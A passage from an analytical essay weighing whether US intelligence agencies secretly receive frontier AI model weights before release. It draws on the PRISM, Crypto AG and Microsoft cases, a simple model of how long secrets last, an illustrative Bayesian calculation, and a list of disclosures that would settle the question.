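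To rule out A for its own models, a company would have to state something like, "We have never sent the weights of any model, encrypted or not, to a government agency, a national laboratory or a contractor acting for one before the model's public release, and we know of nobody who has taken them." Someone with full access to the company's transfer records should sign the statement, preferably under oath. Signing a false version would be a serious risk, so a company with something to hide would probably change a few words or decline to comment. Declining is uninformative by itself. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment on the Mythos tests that an official had confirmed.

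### How much silence proves

Governments have kept arrangements with technology companies secret for years, and in one case for half a century. Companies have also announced government access themselves.

| Arrangement | Began | Became public | Time secret | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | September 2007 | June 2013 | 5 years 9 months | Edward Snowden leaked documents |
| CIA ownership of Crypto AG | June 1970 | February 2020 | 49 years 8 months | Journalists obtained an internal CIA history |
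| Microsoft's Government Security Program | January 2003 | January 2003 | None | Microsoft announced it |

Under PRISM, the NSA collected emails, chats and files from nine American internet companies. Microsoft joined first. Apple joined last, in October 2012, and its part stayed secret for only about eight months. Some evidence was public much earlier. Congress had openly passed the law behind the programme, and in January 2009 a secret appeals court published a redacted ruling against an unnamed company (Yahoo) that had resisted an order. An attentive reader could have worked out that the government was compelling internet companies to hand over data, but not which companies or on what scale.

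Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it in 1970 and weakened many of its machines so they could read customers' messages. Most of the staff didn't know. Suspicions grew after Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992, and The Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 that the NSA had rigged the machines. Proof that the CIA had owned the company didn't emerge for another 25 years.

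Microsoft's programme let governments inspect the source code of Windows. Russia and NATO were among the first to sign up, and China followed within weeks. Governments could look for hidden weaknesses but could not freely copy or change the code, which is roughly what level 3 access would be for an AI model. Microsoft had good reason to announce the programme because it wanted to reassure foreign customers who were considering Linux, the open-source alternative. OpenAI and Anthropic have also announced some of their classified installations. If a US spy agency got every new model first, they would have much less reason to announce it, because the news could frighten foreign customers away. Their announcements of ordinary installations are therefore weak evidence that there are no unusual ones.

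A simple model turns these durations into a rough measure of what silence is worth. If a secret has the same chance of coming out in every year, and such secrets last $T$ years on average, the chance that one is still secret after $t$ years is

$s = e^{-t/T}$

Suppose routine early transfers began with the first testing agreements in August 2024, about 2.25 years ago. If such secrets last as long on average as PRISM did, there is a 68% chance that the public would still not know. If they last as long as Crypto AG did, the chance is 96%. Each estimate bases an average on a single case, and the comparison omits secrets that never came out. Still, on either figure, two years without disclosure is only weak evidence against A.

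Like PRISM and unlike Crypto AG, Hypothesis A would involve a company that the government doesn't own, whose staff may disagree with the arrangement. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive publicly affirmed a whistleblower from his own company, according to Hard Reset. But moving one file every few months would take fewer people than maintaining PRISM's continuous flow of data, so it would be easier to hide.

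News about the NSA and Mythos has come out quickly. Export controls cut off some NSA analysts' access to Mythos 5 after 12 June, and Nextgov published *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026) on 23 June. However, officials had motives to talk during a public quarrel, and they may be quieter about a company on good terms with the administration. Even in this case, where an unusual amount has leaked, the public still doesn't know for certain who held the weights. Journalists found out that the NSA was using a model, lost part of its access and may have had engineers on site, but they could learn all of this without being told where the weights were stored.

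The official testing scheme is just as hard for outsiders to examine, because the government publishes neither the August framework nor its evaluations under it. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, said "we wouldn't know" if governments were using potentially harmful abilities of new models.

### A worked example with made-up numbers

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine several pieces of uncertain evidence. It starts with a probability for each hypothesis and multiplies it by how likely each piece of evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. The results are then scaled so that they add up to 100%:

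$P(H_i \mid E) = \dfrac{P(H_i) \prod_j P(E_j \mid H_i)}{\sum_k P(H_k) \prod_j P(E_j \mid H_k)}$

Here $H_i$ is one of the hypotheses and each $E_j$ is a piece of evidence. The numbers in the table below are only illustrative.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Known installations on classified networks | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Chip shortage kept agencies from testing the newest ChatGPT | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
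| Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Officials preferred to receive models near release | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No public report of routine early transfers | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Result | 4.0% | 94.5% | 1.5% |

The installations nearly rule out C, because OpenAI has said that Los Alamos ran its "then-frontier o3 reasoning model". They don't help us choose between A and B, since an agency with early copies would probably have ordinary installations too.

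The next three rows count against A. An agency that received every new model would probably have found enough hardware to test OpenAI's latest. It would also have been less exposed to the loss of Mythos 5 and had little reason to want models later. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief data scientist at the NSA, told reporters in May that the intelligence community needs the best AI "on a timeline that matches the threat", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. His remark also sounds more like a complaint about delay than a description of A, though he had left the agency and may not have known its latest arrangements.

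The estimated probability of silence if A is true is 0.7, close to the figure from PRISM. Together, the evidence lowers the odds of A relative to B by a factor of about ten.

The table below shows how the final probability of A depends on its starting probability and the weight given to silence. B and C split the remaining starting probability in the same proportions as before.

| Starting probability of A | Silence counts for nothing (1) | PRISM-like secrecy (0.7) | Secrets come out quickly (0.3) | Tightly held programme |
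|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 7.7% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| 50% | 19.1% | 14.2% | 6.6% | 61.2% |

How much weight someone gives to silence affects the result less than the probability they start with. Someone who starts at 50% and gives silence no weight still ends at about 19%.

The last column shows the calculation's main weakness. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent of each other under each hypothesis. But if a handful of NSA specialists secretly received every model, the officials who complained about chips wouldn't know, the analysts who lost Mythos 5 would never have had those copies, and the people who designed the framework might not have known about them. Tight secrecy would then explain all the evidence against A, making every piece as likely under A as under B. A's probability would rise slightly from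 its starting point, only because C had been eliminated.

Evidence of this kind can't rule out such a programme, so any estimate depends mostly on the programme's starting probability, which should be well below 20%. The programme would need a developer willing to deliver each new model and staff who kept quiet each time. It would also need hardware that other officials didn't notice, while the White House was openly complaining that national security staff had worse AI than the public. A is more likely than an industry-wide programme because it would be true even if only one developer took part, but no public evidence so far supports it.

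### Disclosures that would decide the matter

A few specific disclosures would be worth more than any amount of reasoning from silence. These would confirm A:

- A developer's transfer records and an agency's custody log that show matching hashes for several models in a row, each within days of the end of training. The developer or the agency could release them, or an inspector general could confirm that they match.
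- A contract or a directive that requires delivery at the end of training. The White House could declassify the relevant part of the annex to NSPM-11 if the requirement is there, and a developer could disclose a contract if secrecy rules allowed. Proof that the deliveries took place would still be necessary.
- Sworn testimony about the same standing procedure from staff of both a developer and an agency, with dates that agree. The congressional intelligence committees could take it in private and publish the conclusion.

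Excluding A is harder, because somebody has to show that no such copies exist:

- A report by the inspector general of the intelligence community, after a search that included the most restricted programmes, that no agency routinely receives closed models before release. The report would have to cover contractors and national laboratories, and would be good only up to its date.
- A full denial, signed under oath, from each leading developer. This would leave out only thefts that the developers hadn't noticed.
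- The text of the August 2026 framework, which the White House or any participating company could seek to publish. A rule that models stay on the developer's servers would exclude the framework as a route, though not a separate secret arrangement. The text might also show whether companies may share models with foreign governments, which Conner lists as an open question.

The remaining disclosures would confirm B or decide how much of C survives:

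- A dated list of closed models on classified networks, with the date training ended, the date of release and the date of installation for each. The Department of War and the Department of Energy could publish one without naming the networks. Dates near or after release would confirm B if A had been excluded.
- The custody terms of the NSA's contract with Anthropic, and of OpenAI's agreement with Los Alamos. Either side could publish them, and a court could unseal them if they became evidence in a case.
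- Proof that no closed model's weights are on any government network, at Los Alamos or elsewhere. This would confirm C and exclude B, but OpenAI would have to retract its own account of o3.
- A technical audit showing that developers or cloud contractors hold the decryption keys at every site. AWS, the developers and the agencies would all have to cooperate. Copies on government networks would still exist, but no agency could run one without outside help, so C would be true in the stricter sense of custody.
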